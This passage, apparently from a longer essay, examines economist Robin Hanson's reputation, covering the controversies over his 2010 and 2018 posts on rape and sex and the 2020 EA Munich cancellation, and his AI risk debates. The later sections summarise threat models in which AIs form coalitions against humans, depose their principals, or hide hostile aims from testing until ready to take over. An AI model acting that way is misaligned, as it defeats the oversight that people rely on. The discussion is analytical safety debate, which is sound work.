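Much of the anger at Hanson comes from two blog posts, neither of them about AI. In 2010 he compared rape with cuckoldry, and in 2018 he compared unequal access to sex with unequal income. In August 2020 an effective altruism group in Munich cancelled a talk he was going to give on tort law, largely because of what he had written about rape and sex. If his reputation could lose him an audience for a talk on tort law, it might also have lost him one for his views on AI.

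### The 2010 post

In 2009 Hanson wrote two posts asking why the law punishes rape far more than cuckoldry, in which a man unknowingly raises a child that his wife had with someone else. He argued that cuckoldry does more reproductive harm than rape, so he expected people to have evolved similarly strong feelings about both. Readers objected that what a man doesn't know can't hurt him and that many men don't mind raising children who aren't genetically theirs. They also said that rape has direct physical effects and more often leads to a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress.

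In November 2010 Hanson returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias and tried to remove some of these differences. He asked readers to imagine a "gentle silent rape", in which a man drugs a woman unconscious and rapes her "gently", leaving her with no noticeable injury or memory of it, and then tries to keep it secret. He added that the rapist could be someone she knows, and that the law could punish a cuckolding mother in a way that doesn't take money from her child, "perhaps torture". He expected most people to say even then that the law should punish the rape far more than the cuckoldry, although he thought most farming societies had taken the opposite view. A colleague had suggested to him that this was simply gender bias, and he asked readers for other explanations.

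Consent is an obvious objection to Hanson's comparison of rape and cuckoldry. A reader replied under the post that violating a person is different from violating a contract, and that cuckoldry is closer to breaking a contract. On this view, the rape is a grave wrong even if the woman never finds out, because the man used her body without her agreement. The main difference between rape and cuckoldry therefore remains even when there is no injury or memory. Hanson did not include this objection in his list of the counterarguments he had heard. He cited evidence that most men would rather be raped than cuckolded, but the victim in his example is a woman, and men's preferences for themselves can't show how bad the rape is for her.

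Hanson complained on 1 December that almost all of the first 95 comments had ignored the words "gentle silent" and argued about ordinary rape. In October 2013 he added a warning for readers who might find the subject disturbing.

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a different objection in *Truth is more realistic than fiction* (2025), after news from France about a man who had drugged his wife for years, raped her and brought other men to their home to rape her. Gelman argued that nothing like Hanson's example exists in reality, and that the phrase minimises a real crime by attaching "impossible modifying qualifiers" to it. One of his readers added that the drugging alone had done the woman terrible harm before she knew about the rapes. Others defended the method, since philosophers often use unrealistic cases such as the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to push one man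 in front of a trolley to save several people. Gelman replied that he has the same issue with the trolley problem. His objection works well against drawing legal conclusions from the example, because the law has to deal with real drugs and real rapists. It is less useful on the question of principle, which the argument from consent answers directly.

Another defender on Gelman's blog said that critics had misunderstood Hanson's purpose. Hanson had been arguing for mandatory paternity tests, so he wanted to show that cuckoldry is very bad, not that rape is mild. The defender is probably right about that. But readers who are told that two harms are comparable can revise their opinion of either one. Those who are already sure that cuckoldry is minor will take Hanson to be saying that some rapes are minor too.

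The post reached a much larger audience in November 2014 through the Bloomberg columnist Noah Smith. His column *Economics is a dismal science for women* included it as an example of the sexism that economists tolerate, though he misdated it to 2011. Smith wrote that he could find no outcry and no retraction, while a physicist who had recently worn a shirt with pin-up girls on it had needed to apologise repeatedly. His stronger evidence, which didn't involve Hanson, was a study by two economists and two psychologists. It found that women in economics were promoted less than men with similar publication records, a gap absent from most other academic fields. If Smith was right about the silence, the post did little harm to Hanson's reputation among economists in its first four years. It also didn't prevent the 2016 grant for his AI research.

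### The 2018 post and the press

Hanson published *Two Types of Envy* on 26 April 2018, shortly after a van attack in Toronto. A post on the suspect's Facebook page had hailed an "Incel Rebellion". "Incel" is short for "involuntarily celibate" and refers to someone who can't find a sexual partner. The word has become associated with an online movement of men who are violently hostile to women.

The post was mainly about people who worry about income inequality. Hanson had long wondered why they focus on differences between families within one nation at one time, which he considered the smallest of at least seven kinds of inequality. He suggested that they remind the poor of their low rank to induce envy and political action, and that they celebrate past revolutions partly because the possibility of violence strengthens their demands. He then argued that people with little access to sex might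 suffer about as much as people with low incomes, and that incels could also organise, lobby for redistribution and hint at violence. Yet few people seemed to care about both kinds of inequality. Hanson observed that cultural elites give high status to concern about income and low status to concern about sex. He makes similar arguments in *The Elephant in the Brain*.

A sentence in brackets caused the trouble: "Sex could be directly redistributed, or cash might be redistributed in compensation." Many readers took the first half to mean forcing women to have sex with men. The next day Hanson added that he had meant both sexes, that "redistribute" literally means to change a distribution, and that rape and slavery are far from the only ways to do that. He said that cash might make people more attractive or pay for legal prostitution, and that others had suggested promoting monogamy. He also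 said he was not very attracted to redistribution of any kind, apart from insurance.

In *Own Troll*, the philosopher John Holbo (2018) thought the post was a provocation that had backfired. As he read it, Hanson wanted to embarrass supporters of income redistribution by implying that they must also accept forced redistribution of sex, and that envy is behind both. Holbo thought it was easy to explain why someone might favour redistributing income but not sex, whereas Hanson now had to explain that he wasn't in favour of rape.

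Hanson waited two months before answering at length. In *Comparing Income & Sex Redistribution*, posted on 26 June, he started from the premise that an extra unit of a good thing is usually worth more to people who have little of it, so inequality in that thing is regrettable, other things being equal. He thought this applied to sex as well as income. Both come mostly from pairings between particular people, and just as income policies let either side refuse a particular job, he said a good sex policy should let either person refuse a particular partner. He added that societies had long influenced who has sex with whom, for example by limiting the number of wives a man could have or by separating student dormitories by gender. He repeated that he neither supported nor opposed any specific policy.

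A day later, in *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics*, he quoted and answered nine articles from eight popular media outlets. One was Jordan Weissmann's Slate article "Is Robin Hanson America's Creepiest Economist?" Weissmann called the post a lame attempt to liken people who worry about income inequality to incels. He also objected to Hanson's comparison of cuckoldry and rape. He wrote that people fear rape because they regard their bodies as sacred and vulnerable, and that anyone baffled by this showed a lack of human understanding "as well as intellectual laziness." He thought a reader of the blog could easily conclude that Hanson "believes men are owed sex." Hanson replied that he had denied this and Weissmann knew it, and that academics are often expected to study policies without taking a position on them. He added that saying another act may be as harmful as rape does not minimise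 rape.

Jia Tolentino, writing in The New Yorker, called the post a "flippantly dehumanizing thought experiment" and contrasted it with a rigorous essay by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. She argued that incels want male supremacy, not a fairer distribution of sex, and that nobody can redistribute women's bodies like a natural resource. Hanson considered Tolentino's phrase an unjustified dig. He said he cared little about the aims of a tiny group of activists and was interested in sexual inequality in general. He told writers who said he had proposed a right to sex, "I didn't suggest a right or entitlement for men."

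The April post supports that denial. A writer at Econlib (2018) also pointed out that Hanson did not advocate redistributing sex, and called Weissmann's article a hatchet job. But the post did not explain what direct redistribution would involve. Hanson gave examples the next day, and did not mention either person's right to refuse until June. His first readers had to guess what he meant in the context he had given them, which was a violent attack.

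Hanson's reply didn't fully address a weakness in the comparison. Alexandra Scaggs argued in the Financial Times that wealth is transferable and sex is not. Hanson answered that a job is also an agreement between two people that neither can transfer, yet governments redistribute income. But they do this by taxing the money a job produces and giving it to someone else, while the job stays where it is, and sex produces nothing similar to transfer. The closest equivalent is Hanson's cash compensation, which redistributes money rather than sex. A commenter on his June post argued similarly that people can enjoy food the state has given them, but much of a relationship's value comes from the other person having chosen it. A right to refuse prevents coercion, but it doesn't ensure that the other person wants the relationship.

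Hanson guessed that people were so angry because campaigners on gender had long claimed that many men hate women but found it hard to point to such men in public, so when incels appeared they talked about little else. In *A Pullable Thread of the Social Fabric*, he took the hostile tweets as a weak sign that political polarisation would get worse. These explanations may be partly right, but they concern his critics' motives. By his own account, some critics had also given him reasons for their objections. He listed ten of these reasons and rejected most of them.

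None of the passages Hanson quoted from the nine articles mentions his work on AI. The press later ignored his paper on job automation, so a general reader was much more likely to have heard of him for his posts about sex than for his work on AI and automation.

### How the Munich group cancelled his talk

EA Munich, a group run by eight volunteers, invited Hanson in mid-July 2020 to speak at its August meetup. He agreed to talk about reforming tort law, which lets people sue over harm done to them. The organisers expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August, while advertising the event at several other institutions, they learned about criticism of some of his work. Some of them had not known his writing, and the others had not thought of the past controversies.

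The Munich organisers contacted the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports local groups, and its staff said either decision could be reasonable. They then voted six to one to cancel, with one neutral. In their statement, the organisers said the strongest argument for going ahead was that they didn't want to encourage "cancel culture" or restrict effective altruism to uncontroversial ideas. They planned to hold a discussion of that problem instead of the talk.

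The organisers gave several reasons, but said they disagreed among themselves about how strong these were. They worried that people might connect Hanson's controversial statements with effective altruism, which would be a particular problem for a group that regularly introduces newcomers to the movement. They also weren't confident that they could moderate a heated discussion. The organisers objected to the statements themselves as well, writing that even if Hanson was only exploring hypothetical cases, people often treat such cases as recommendations, or use the speaker's standing to make them respectable. They feared that this could "rekindle misogynistic sentiments" and undo some of the progress women have made. They also mentioned a tweet of his about Juneteenth, the American holiday that marks the end of slavery.

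The tort law proposal had little to do with this. A CEA staff member who advised the group had looked at a recording of a similar talk and noticed only that Hanson suggested torture as a possible penalty without addressing the objections. She advised the organisers on how to support anyone who was upset if the talk went ahead. The group wrote that Hanson "has raised interesting and valuable ideas" and linked to the recording for people who wanted to hear them.

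Someone who attended a later debrief with the organisers gave a somewhat different account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wrote that nearly all the worries were about how outsiders would react. One fear was that protesters would disrupt the event, as they had some talks by the philosopher Peter Singer, who is very controversial in Germany because of his views on disability. Dislike of Hanson's opinions was only a minor factor, according to this account, and the organisers who spoke said they would have enjoyed hearing him. One organiser agreed with this summary and added that a potential partner organisation had found the negative press and said it couldn't work with the group if it hosted him. The organiser also said that only one of the group's last fifteen speakers had been a woman, and worried that hosting Hanson could make women feel less welcome.

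The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. By the time of the debrief, many people had criticised the group for cancelling, so the organisers had some reason to stress outside pressure and play down their own objections. But in a public statement, one would expect a group to present fear of bad publicity as a matter of principle. In both accounts, the organisers were worried about what other people would think of them.

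Before the longer statement came out, Hanson tweeted about the cancellation and indicated that the group had not adequately explained it. A CEA employee thought that people who had read only Hanson's tweets would see the group very differently from people who had been to a few of its meetings.

The cancellation is good evidence that Hanson's reputation suffers because some people find it embarrassing to be associated with him. The Munich organisers wrote that they valued his ideas but didn't want to be associated with him. They had been happy to invite him in July, when both posts were already years old. The difference by August was that someone outside the group had brought up the criticism.

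The cancellation is much weaker evidence about the reception of his views on AI. Hanson lost an online audience of perhaps thirty people for a talk on tort law, and nobody involved appears to have discussed his views on AI. Bad publicity is also a greater risk for a newcomers' meetup than for a research funder or a journal, so the decision can't show how AI researchers would treat his work. The 2016 grant might suggest that attitudes hardened after the press coverage of 2018, but the grant came from a large foundation and the cancellation from eight volunteers, and the two groups might have acted differently from each other in any year.

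### The argument on the EA Forum

The same CEA employee, writing in a personal capacity, tried to be fair to everyone in *Some thoughts on the EA Munich // Robin Hanson incident*. The post recommends choosing speakers for their best ideas rather than their most controversial ones, but adds that a small group has a good reason not to host someone if most of its members don't want to. The employee thought the Slate article was uncharitable, but also that many people are uncomfortable with Hanson for some of the reasons it gives.

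The author thought that some of Hanson's writing had probably been "detrimental to his own influence", and that his best ideas would have had a better chance of improving the world without it. In the author's view, much of the attention Hanson got went to ideas he probably didn't care about very much, and other economists in his department had written thousands of posts, many of them also controversial, more productively. The author allowed that the controversies might bring more readers to Hanson's good ideas, perhaps enough to outweigh the damage, but added, "I really don't know."

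It would be difficult to know whether the scandals brought Hanson more readers than they lost him. Someone would have to count the people who came to him through a scandal and stayed for his other work, and the people who would have read him if not for the scandal, and there is hardly any record of the second group. Some readers also leave for unrelated reasons. A commenter on Gelman's blog said he had lost interest when Hanson began to concentrate on uploading minds to computers and on why no aliens have appeared.

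In October 2020 a writer who posts as Larks published *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes*, a long argument against the decision. Larks mainly argued that effective altruism grew out of ideas that once offended people, such as the idea that a banker who gives away much of a high salary may do more good than a doctor. Larks concluded that a movement that turns away its more abrasive thinkers may miss the next important idea. Larks described Hanson as one of the movement's oldest intellectual allies and called his work on AI takeoff, among other subjects, groundbreaking. The post also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that Hanson's ability to produce several hugely important ideas was clearly connected to his tone-deaf and sometimes offensive style. If so, Hanson could not simply have left out the offensive posts and kept the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the CEA employee's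 comparison of Hanson to his colleagues, who seem to have done something like that.

Another commenter credited Hanson with contributing to many of the movement's core debates, including the one about AI takeoff. The cancellation made this person feel less inclined to work with others in effective altruism, and they suggested that the Munich group invite Hanson again. A third disputed that Hanson was an ally, saying that he had called altruism a form of signaling with selfish motives and did not seem to mind whether his controversies harmed the movement. This commenter thought Hanson was smart and had some good ideas, and believed he deserved the respect due to any decent academic but no special loyalty.

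In these comments on the dispute over his reputation, at least two people brought up his work on AI takeoff, unprompted, as a reason to value him. This doesn't show that they agreed with him, since people can consider someone important to a debate and still think he was wrong. One commenter who opposed the cancellation said that he respected Hanson quite a lot but probably wouldn't want him at his birthday party, and people with that attitude might well read his work on AI without wanting to associate with him.

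Commenters also disagreed about whether a group should ever give in to outside pressure. Some argued that giving in encourages more threats, so a group should refuse on principle. Others replied that critics are not always bullies. For example, a student might sincerely believe that hosting Hanson does harm, and plan to protest and to criticise the group in the student newspaper whether or not this stops the event. If she tells the organisers beforehand, she is warning them, and they may be able to find a compromise. The partner organisation in Munich seems closer to this case, since declining to work with a group because of its choice of speaker is an ordinary decision. In practice, though, an outside organisation's opinion of Hanson counted for more than the organisers' own interest in hearing him.

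Most of the people who commented opposed the cancellation. The CEA employee, who also disagreed with it, said that people within effective altruism had widely criticized it and very few had supported it, and came to think that the movement opposed cancel culture even more than expected. The comments are not a representative sample, however. The employee's experience with anonymous surveys suggested that people who want more attention to diversity speak up less on the forum than their numbers would predict. People on both sides had also said privately that they were afraid to post their views. It is fairly safe to conclude that many active members objected to treating Hanson this way, but there is no way to tell from the comments how many others quietly avoid him.

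### Decoupling

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what listeners may conclude from a statement. Decoupling means judging a statement apart from what it suggests about the speaker's morals or politics. Someone who decouples readily can treat "gentle silent rape" as a puzzle about harm and punishment, while someone who doesn't will wonder about the character of the person asking.

Hanson discussed this on Twitter and then with a LessWrong commenter. He was responding to a description of "low-decouplers", people who hear one meaning even when a speaker has explicitly said he means another. Hanson thought they choose to hear it, knowing that enough of their associates will make the same choice. He said everyone else can choose differently and shouldn't let them decide what words mean.

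The commenter replied that it isn't only a choice. He argued that what people assert about the facts is often good evidence of their morals and politics, and that many who say "I don't mean that" secretly do, so a listener isn't unreasonable to suspect it. In a private message, which the commenter published with permission, Hanson accepted that people can suspect others of many things on weak clues, but he wanted a higher standard of evidence for public accusations meant to get someone fired or a speech cancelled. The commenter was inclined to agree, though he said this wasn't obvious from the tweet, and he thought it was harder to understand why standards had fallen so low.

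Both of them can be right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 5% of economics bloggers despise women, and that those who do are eight times as likely as the others to write a post like Hanson's. The probability that the writer of such a post despises women is then about 30% (the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19). The post is strong evidence, and a reader has good reason to be warier. But the accusation is still more likely to be false than true, so it would be unfair to act on it in public without knowing more.

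A writer who makes startling comparisons about everything, including medicine, charity and schools, might well have written the post whatever he thought of women, so the post is weaker evidence of contempt. If contempt for women makes him only twice as likely to write it, the probability that he feels such contempt rises from 5% to just under 10%. Hanson's habitual contrarianism should therefore partly protect him from moral conclusions, just as it makes his unsupported claims less persuasive. But people who know only that post can't make this allowance, and they were the people the Munich organisers were worried about.

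Hanson's posts are not evidence about whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden jump, even if a reader concludes from them that he is callous. They could still affect trust in his judgement, because he left out consent, which is not an obscure idea, when he listed explanations for why people treat rape as worse. Readers who think he missed something so plain on a subject they understand may wonder what he is missing in a forecast that nobody can check. Any loss of trust would be due to poor judgement rather than embarrassment, and it should be small, because a person can reason badly about rape and well about economic growth.

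## His 2022 complaint of being left out, and the replies

On 23 June 2022 Hanson wrote on his blog that he had once been part of the conversation about AI risk but now seemed "no longer part of it". As far as he could tell, nobody in it had engaged him on the subject for years. The post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, argues for leaving most AI problems until they appear, and ends by asking readers what he is missing. Several people told him what they thought he was missing, as others had in 2019 and 2020.

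### What he complained of

Hanson was asking for attention, not for credit or agreement. He didn't accuse anyone of using his ideas without naming him, and he knew that most people who write about AI risk disagree with him. He admitted that he had read only a small fraction of their work since the early years and might be missing something they all understood. But he also thought the field made opinion look more united than it was, because people who consider the subject and aren't convinced move on to something else, and because there is far more money for advocates than for sceptics.

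He had made a similar complaint around the start of August 2017, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. AI risk had become "something of an industry", he wrote, yet he could find almost no recent discussion of how likely foom was, and nothing as deep as his own debate with Yudkowsky. He thought even Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* basically just assumed foom. He was complaining more about neglect of the question than of himself, but by September 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him, he was saying that he personally got little engagement.

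He had also complained in 2019 that his opponents hurried to answer careless remarks by high-status people, and on Hanania's podcast in 2023 he explained why he thought this happens. He said that a group with an unusual view, such as 9/11 conspiracy theorists, would rather answer a famous critic who dismisses it than a less famous one who has looked at the details. A mention by someone prominent is noteworthy, and the group feels vindicated when a critic gets the details wrong. If this happened to Hanson, his reputation did lose him replies, but only because he wasn't prominent enough, not because of scandal.

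### Why he thought the work could wait

In his 2022 post, Hanson first considers what would happen if AI developed like earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. Many competing firms would sell systems of similar ability, which would improve gradually and replace people one task at a time. He argues that people help and harm each other mainly through roles such as employer, landlord, soldier and criminal, so AIs that took over these roles would do most of their good and harm through them. Competition already limits the harm, since workers can leave a bad employer and armies restrain each other. AIs might be cleverer than humans, but they would have AI rivals, and humans would have AI advisers.

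He then addressed the fear of losing control of AI. He argued that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals stage coups too, and Hanson didn't see why he should worry more about an AI taking over someone else's firm than about a person doing so. He thought liability insurance would deal with AIs that crash cars or planes. As in 2019, he thought most work on control should wait for concrete designs, and he preferred to invest the money now and spend the larger sum once those designs existed.

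This all assumes that no AI suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest. Hanson repeated his reasons for expecting gradual progress, which many AI risk experts largely agreed with. He was "honestly puzzled" why these experts still considered the work urgent when they seemed to reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios. Another possible reason he considered was that AI might speed up social change until the world lost whatever keeps it stable. He replied that people with this fear should try to slow change in general, since much of it has nothing to do with AI.

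### Who had answered him since 2017

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had already answered the question that puzzled Hanson. Dai drafted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* in August 2017 as a reply to the complaint Hanson posted that month. Hanson had no way of knowing about the reply until Dai published it in 2019, after Hanson returned to the subject on 14 February with *How Lumpy AI Services?*.

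Dai gave four reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom:

- Property rights may not survive if AIs become far more capable than humans, even if many AIs advance together.
- Giving an AI human values probably makes it more expensive to design and run, so if AIs without them come first, the others may never catch up.
- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours.
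- Superintelligent AIs may be able to change what people believe and want, in which case legal ownership would protect nobody.

Hanson and Dai then argued for several rounds in the comments. Hanson said that if people will know much more later, and can turn today's resources into larger ones, "the temptation to wait should be strong." Others objected that money doesn't speed up research in proportion. One reader guessed that a software project's output grows with the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would only triple the output. Another said that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein. Dai added that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money, so a fund saved for later might buy little. Dai also thought the safest methods might depend on philosophical problems that take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that solving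 them would help much.

Much of their disagreement was about timing. Hanson said that human-level AI wasn't remotely close and asked for the best argument that it was. Dai admitted to not having a really good one, and instead quoted an interview in which Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them, though they look much less extreme in 2026.

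Hanson also discounted what AI safety researchers said because they worked in the field. He argued that people in any research area ask for more funding for it, so outsiders can't make a habit of believing them. Dai replied that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's safety research and could earn more elsewhere, and that Dai's own safety work was almost entirely unpaid. The reply was reasonable, and it offered the kind of outside evidence that Hanson himself asks contrarians to provide.

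A second discussion began in April 2019 with Hanson's post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which criticised Christiano and drew a reply from him. Hanson treated Christiano's fears as an agency problem, in which a principal hires an agent with his own interests. Economists measure how serious the problem is by agency rents, roughly what agents gain at their principals' expense. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable person.

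Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had replied by late May in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. In the discussion below his post, he pointed out that advisers sometimes depose rulers, and that the economic literature rarely if ever lists this among agency problems. Another participant said the useful test was whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, because equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom does no extra harm. Armstrong also thought the real issue was whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs, which Hanson's economic argument didn't address.

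Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then examined the economics in detail in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, which appeared in February 2020. They took up Hanson's criticism of Christiano, named him as its source, and thanked both men for comments. They concluded that the literature's findings don't transfer easily to AI, because economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. But they agreed with Hanson a little, in that they thought agency rents might still help to predict how much wealth and influence AIs would gain.

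No comparable public reply is known from the next two years and four months, so Hanson's statement that nobody had engaged him for "years" is roughly right for the period just before he made it, though not for 2019. But he had also given people little to answer. Hanania's list of Hanson's main pieces on AI risk has nothing between April 2019 and May 2022. A LessWrong user who shared the new post on 26 June 2022 introduced it by saying that Hanson had been quiet for a while.

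Hanson's post did not discuss Dai's four reasons or the study of agency. He may have thought that neither answered him, but he could have said why. Anyone who remembered those exchanges had some reason to doubt that another reply would accomplish more.

### The replies in June 2022

The longest reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had written "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He replied under *Linkpost*, the first LessWrong page to share Hanson's post, and began by explaining why he didn't feel much like answering. He thought Hanson "isn't engaging with the arguments for risk" and was giving his own argument for safety instead. Christiano feared that AIs would seize power even though he didn't expect sudden jumps, so Kokotajlo thought Hanson should read him and say which premise was wrong. Hanson had tried something like that in 2019.

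Kokotajlo answered at length anyway. Hanson had written that Yudkowsky expects all advanced AIs to merge into a single system, ending competition between them. Kokotajlo quoted a recent statement by Yudkowsky that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. They could do that without merging, just as the European powers divided much of the world between them despite constantly fighting each other. Kokotajlo also considered what would happen if humans joined most of the AIs against one of them. After winning, the coalition might turn on another member, and humans would be an increasingly likely target because they would be getting weaker relative to the AIs.

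Hanson read Kokotajlo's story and said he didn't see what was wrong with the future it described. Kokotajlo explained that the catastrophe would probably come in 2027 or 2028, in a part he had never got round to writing. Hanson said he could believe that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. He also rejected a comparison with how humans came to dominate horses, saying that horses didn't build humans and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

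In reply, Kokotajlo imagined an Atlantis that Europeans discover in 1500. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants and craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans in Atlantis outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans would lose power long before that, even though the Europeans had started out serving them.

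The Atlantis analogy is a good answer to the idea that AIs will be safe because they begin as our employees. It is less convincing about coalitions, because Europeans in Atlantis would have an obvious shared identity, while Hanson's AIs would come from rival firms and work for different owners. Kokotajlo had anticipated this objection by suggesting that the AIs might all be copies of one model, or of a few similar ones. His suggestion looks stronger now that a few companies run very many copies of the same systems.

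One commenter in the thread thought Hanson had "a pretty good argument" if advanced AI was a century away, and cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that gave a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI this century. Another answered that the remaining two-thirds chance of transformative AI was easily enough to make AI the most important problem in the world. Hanson replied that the probability alone isn't enough, and that there must also be something useful to do now that is better than investing the money and spending it when concrete problems appear.

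### The 2023 restatement and "Contra Hanson on AI Risk"

After ChatGPT alarmed many people, Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk, Again* on 3 March 2023. He still expected AI to make the economy grow much faster. He judged from earlier transitions that the change would take about a decade, which he considered plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

He also returned to agency rents. AIs would be culturally more distant from humans than today's managers are, so humans might pay two or four times as much to have AIs run their organisations, but he thought they could afford it. To use invented numbers, if managers now take 5% of what an organisation produces, AIs would take 20%, and the economy doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large after a year. The owners' 80% would then be worth more than thirteen times as much as their 95% had been before. But this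 works only if AIs take a share and leave the rest, and Armstrong worried that the agent might depose the principal. Hanson added in brackets that economists had not yet shown differences in intelligence to be a problem, but that is weak reassurance if, as Carlier and Davidson found, economists have rarely studied such differences.

His other new argument was that regulation might stop AI progress almost completely, as he believes it did with nuclear power. People who worry about AI often assume that slowing it down would only delay its benefits.

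*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong reply, opens with "huge respect" for Hanson's rationality and then goes through his argument piece by piece, starting with his use of past growth. It gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth, you would work out what the explosion does, and it wouldn't matter that a collapse within minutes would be much faster than any earlier economic transition. The post argues that people can tell whether a historical trend applies to a case only after thinking about causes, so the trend adds little.

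Hanson answered that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change the world. The critic still gave no estimate, replying that some fairly simple AI designs must be able to plan their way to almost any goal and asking why the path to the first one should be long. The bomb example is persuasive because physicists understand explosions very well, but nobody had a comparable theory of self-improving AI. Hanson's trend is also a weak guide because, as another LessWrong commenter noted, it consists of three past transitions, so a forecast of the fourth should have very wide error bars.

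Hanson had compared planning for AI now with trying to control twentieth-century technology in the year 1500. The critic accepted that control is hard and that we know little about it, but listed three differences. AI would probably be far more intelligent than a large team of geniuses, would probably wipe us out if we couldn't control it, and would arrive within a decade or two. Hanson believed none of these claims, so the list showed where the two disagreed but gave him no reason to change his mind.

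The most direct disagreement was over what foom requires. Hanson had said a single AI project would have to keep its rivals from using its discovery, solve enormous problems of internal coordination, and be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. The critic thought a superintelligence could build its own economy, could easily coordinate itself, and would be only a small step from being an agent even if it began as a tool. Hanson objected in the comments that the first AI to improve itself would not yet be a superintelligence, so abilities it would have only after foom couldn't explain why its owners had failed to notice and control its early growth.

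Hanson was right about this, but another commenter offered an explanation that didn't depend on superintelligence. Developers had no good measures of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when a model reached them. A careful company might pause, and an impatient employee might then take the discovery to a less careful one. When Hanson said that firms track revenue closely and would investigate if customers started leaving, the commenter replied that a hostile AI was unlikely to drive customers away before it was ready to take over. Hanson's argument about testing seems to need a better answer to this objection, because ordinary testing finds visible faults and a hostile AI would have a reason to hide its faults.

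The critic also said that past panics about automation are no comfort to people who fear what happens once AI reaches roughly human level, and objected to Hanson describing his opponents as acting on a "tiny" risk. The critic remembered surveys showing that more than a third of people working in AI put the danger at 5% or more.

### His character, his arguments and his manner

Nearly all these replies were about Hanson's arguments. None mentioned his writing about sex or cited his habit of taking unpopular positions as a reason to ignore him. The personal remarks were mostly compliments. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* said that Hanson's insights "blow me away constantly" and called his view of AI the "one weird exception". A reader who commented on *AI Risk, Again* became somewhat less worried simply because Hanson, "a pretty smart guy", wasn't worried, but found Yudkowsky's many pages of technical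 argument more persuasive.

The critics objected more to how Hanson argued than to his character. Kokotajlo said that he didn't engage with other people's arguments, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* describes him as "talking past us doomers". Elsewhere on LessWrong, one commenter accused him of flagrant straw men and called the 2022 post trash. Another wondered why he wouldn't argue about AI from first principles when he does so about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. His summary of Yudkowsky's views on merging AIs gives the straw man charge some support, but *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives his description of foom a passing grade. Hanson had also said openly that he had read little of the recent work, which was probably the best reason anyone had for not continuing the conversation.

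One LessWrong commenter denied that the community had failed to engage with arguments like Hanson's, saying that people there had written a great deal about them and had given them more attention than such weak arguments deserved. The commenter may have been Kokotajlo again, since the comment used the same colonial comparison as his. The commenter also thought that Hanson's views had been much more plausible a decade earlier, before large general-purpose models, and that the main debate was now between Yudkowsky and people such as Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who expect more gradual progress.

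If that description is right, Hanson lost his place in the debate to other gradualists. Christiano and Cotra share his doubts about a sudden jump but think AI is dangerous and the work urgent, a combination that puzzled him in 2022. Rationalists could accept their case for gradual progress without accepting his conclusion that most of the work can wait, so it isn't clear that the same argument did better because less controversial people made it.

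The replies can't tell us about people who avoided Hanson because he embarrassed them, since such people would probably not have commented at all.

### The conversations that followed

In 2023 Hanson invited people to discuss AI risk with him rather than waiting for replies. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his summary from that year, lists fourteen conversations with sixteen people, most of which he had already recorded and posted. The people included Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk; Scott Aaronson; the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy; and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. A year after saying he was no longer part of the conversation, he could evidently get well-known participants to talk with him. Most of his controversies about sex were at least five years old by then, and they don't seem to have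 deterred these people.

In 2022, Hanson asked which argument he was missing. He later found a wide range of opinion on all sides, and concluded that the best single explanation for it was how strongly people feel that AIs are "them" rather than "us".

The same post contains some evidence that Hanson wasn't the only one who had trouble persuading people. He quoted a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. He had heard a rumour that the study covered four dangers, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion failed to bring the two groups closer. If the rumour was true, a tenfold gap can remain after careful argument even between people who don't have Hanson's reputation. Hanson told Hanania that the chance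 of a fast AI takeoff ending the world was below 1%.

Yudkowsky is missing from Hanson's list. Hanania wanted to interview both men, but Yudkowsky didn't get back to him. It's unclear why, and one unanswered invitation to someone else's podcast is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's opinion of Hanson.

Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, took Yudkowsky's side in a two-hour debate with Hanson in 2024. He had followed Hanson's views on AI since at least the 2023 restatement, which he added to the posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Robin Hanson* page. Some viewers complained that the debate was more like an interview. Shapira explained that most of his guests hold a few loosely connected beliefs about AI, whereas Hanson had a large structure of claims and studies that took time just to understand. He hoped the debate would be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate, because he thought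 Yudkowsky had already said what he wanted to say to Hanson and had given up on debating him again.

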